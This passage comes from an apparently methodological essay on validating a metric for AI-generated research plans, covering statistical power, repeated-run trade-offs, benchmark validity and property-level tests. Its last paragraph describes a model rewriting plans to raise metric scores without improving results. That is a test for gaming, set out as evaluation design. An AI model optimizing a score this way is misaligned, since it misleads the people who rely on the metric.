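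The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists (the power). For r = 0.25, C is 0.255 and n is about 123.

This assumes that the plans are independent. A laboratory usually wants to compare plans for the same question, so the study should too. With three plans per question, some of the data goes into estimating how hard each question is, and the study needs about 62 questions, or 186 plans.

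Repeated runs involve a trade-off. Suppose that, setting aside differences between questions, plans account for 25% of the variation in single results, executors for 36%, the match between plan and executor for 9%, and chance for 30%. Suppose also that the metric correlates at 0.4 with the plans' long-run average results. The table shows what researchers would find with two designs after adjusting for each executor's average.

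| Design | Correlation in the data | Plans needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per plan, with a random executor | 0.25 | 123 | 123 |
| Three runs by each of two executors | 0.34 | 65 | 390 |

Detecting a link therefore takes fewer runs if the researchers run more plans once each instead of repeating them. But without repeats, they couldn't tell whether a weak correlation came from a poor metric or from noisy results. One compromise is to run 30 of the 123 plans the full six times and the rest once, for a total of 273 runs.

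### What else could explain a correlation

A metric could correlate with results without measuring plan quality. Two standard checks are convergent validity (different measures of the same thing agree) and discriminant validity (measures of different things agree less). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) applies both to 56 benchmarks and 53 models.

A benchmark's marking method can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. In one analysis that separated benchmarks marked by a model judge from all others, sharing a marking method strongly predicted whether two benchmarks ranked models similarly (a coefficient of 0.526), but sharing a subject did not (−0.058). When the analysis divided marking methods into three types, the subject had some influence, but only about half as much as the method.

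If the same model scores both the plans and the finished papers, the two sets of scores may agree because they reflect that model's biases. The outcome measure should come from another source, such as a test on new data, an independent replication, or experts who haven't seen the plan.

A benchmark can also measure a different ability from the one in its name. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled those on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks.

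A plan metric might similarly measure writing ability rather than plan quality. Researchers could check whether it still predicts results when the plans come from the same model and are similar in length and writing quality. They should also compare it with a much simpler method, such as asking a model which plan is better. If the simple method predicts results equally well, the seven properties are unnecessary for choosing a plan, though they may still help diagnose problems.

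Even a correlation that survives these checks wouldn't show that each property matters. Researchers could test each property with pairs of plans that differ only in that property, as Li and colleagues did when they changed only which record a plan put first. For example, executors could carry out the same plan with and without a stopping rule. If the results and costs are similar across many such pairs, stopping rules probably deserve less weight.

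The metric then needs to be tested, with its weights fixed beforehand, in fields that weren't used to design it. An experiment may take an afternoon in machine learning and a year in ecology, so the right weights for cost and checkpoints could differ between fields.

The hardest test of a metric uses plans written to score well on it. A model could rewrite each plan in a set over many rounds to raise its score, and randomly assigned executors could then carry out the original and the rewritten version. If the rewritten plan truly does better in 65% of pairs, a study needs about 85 pairs for an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split. If scores rise but results don't improve, the metric may still be useful for assessing plans whose writers never saw it, but it isn't suitable for training a planner.
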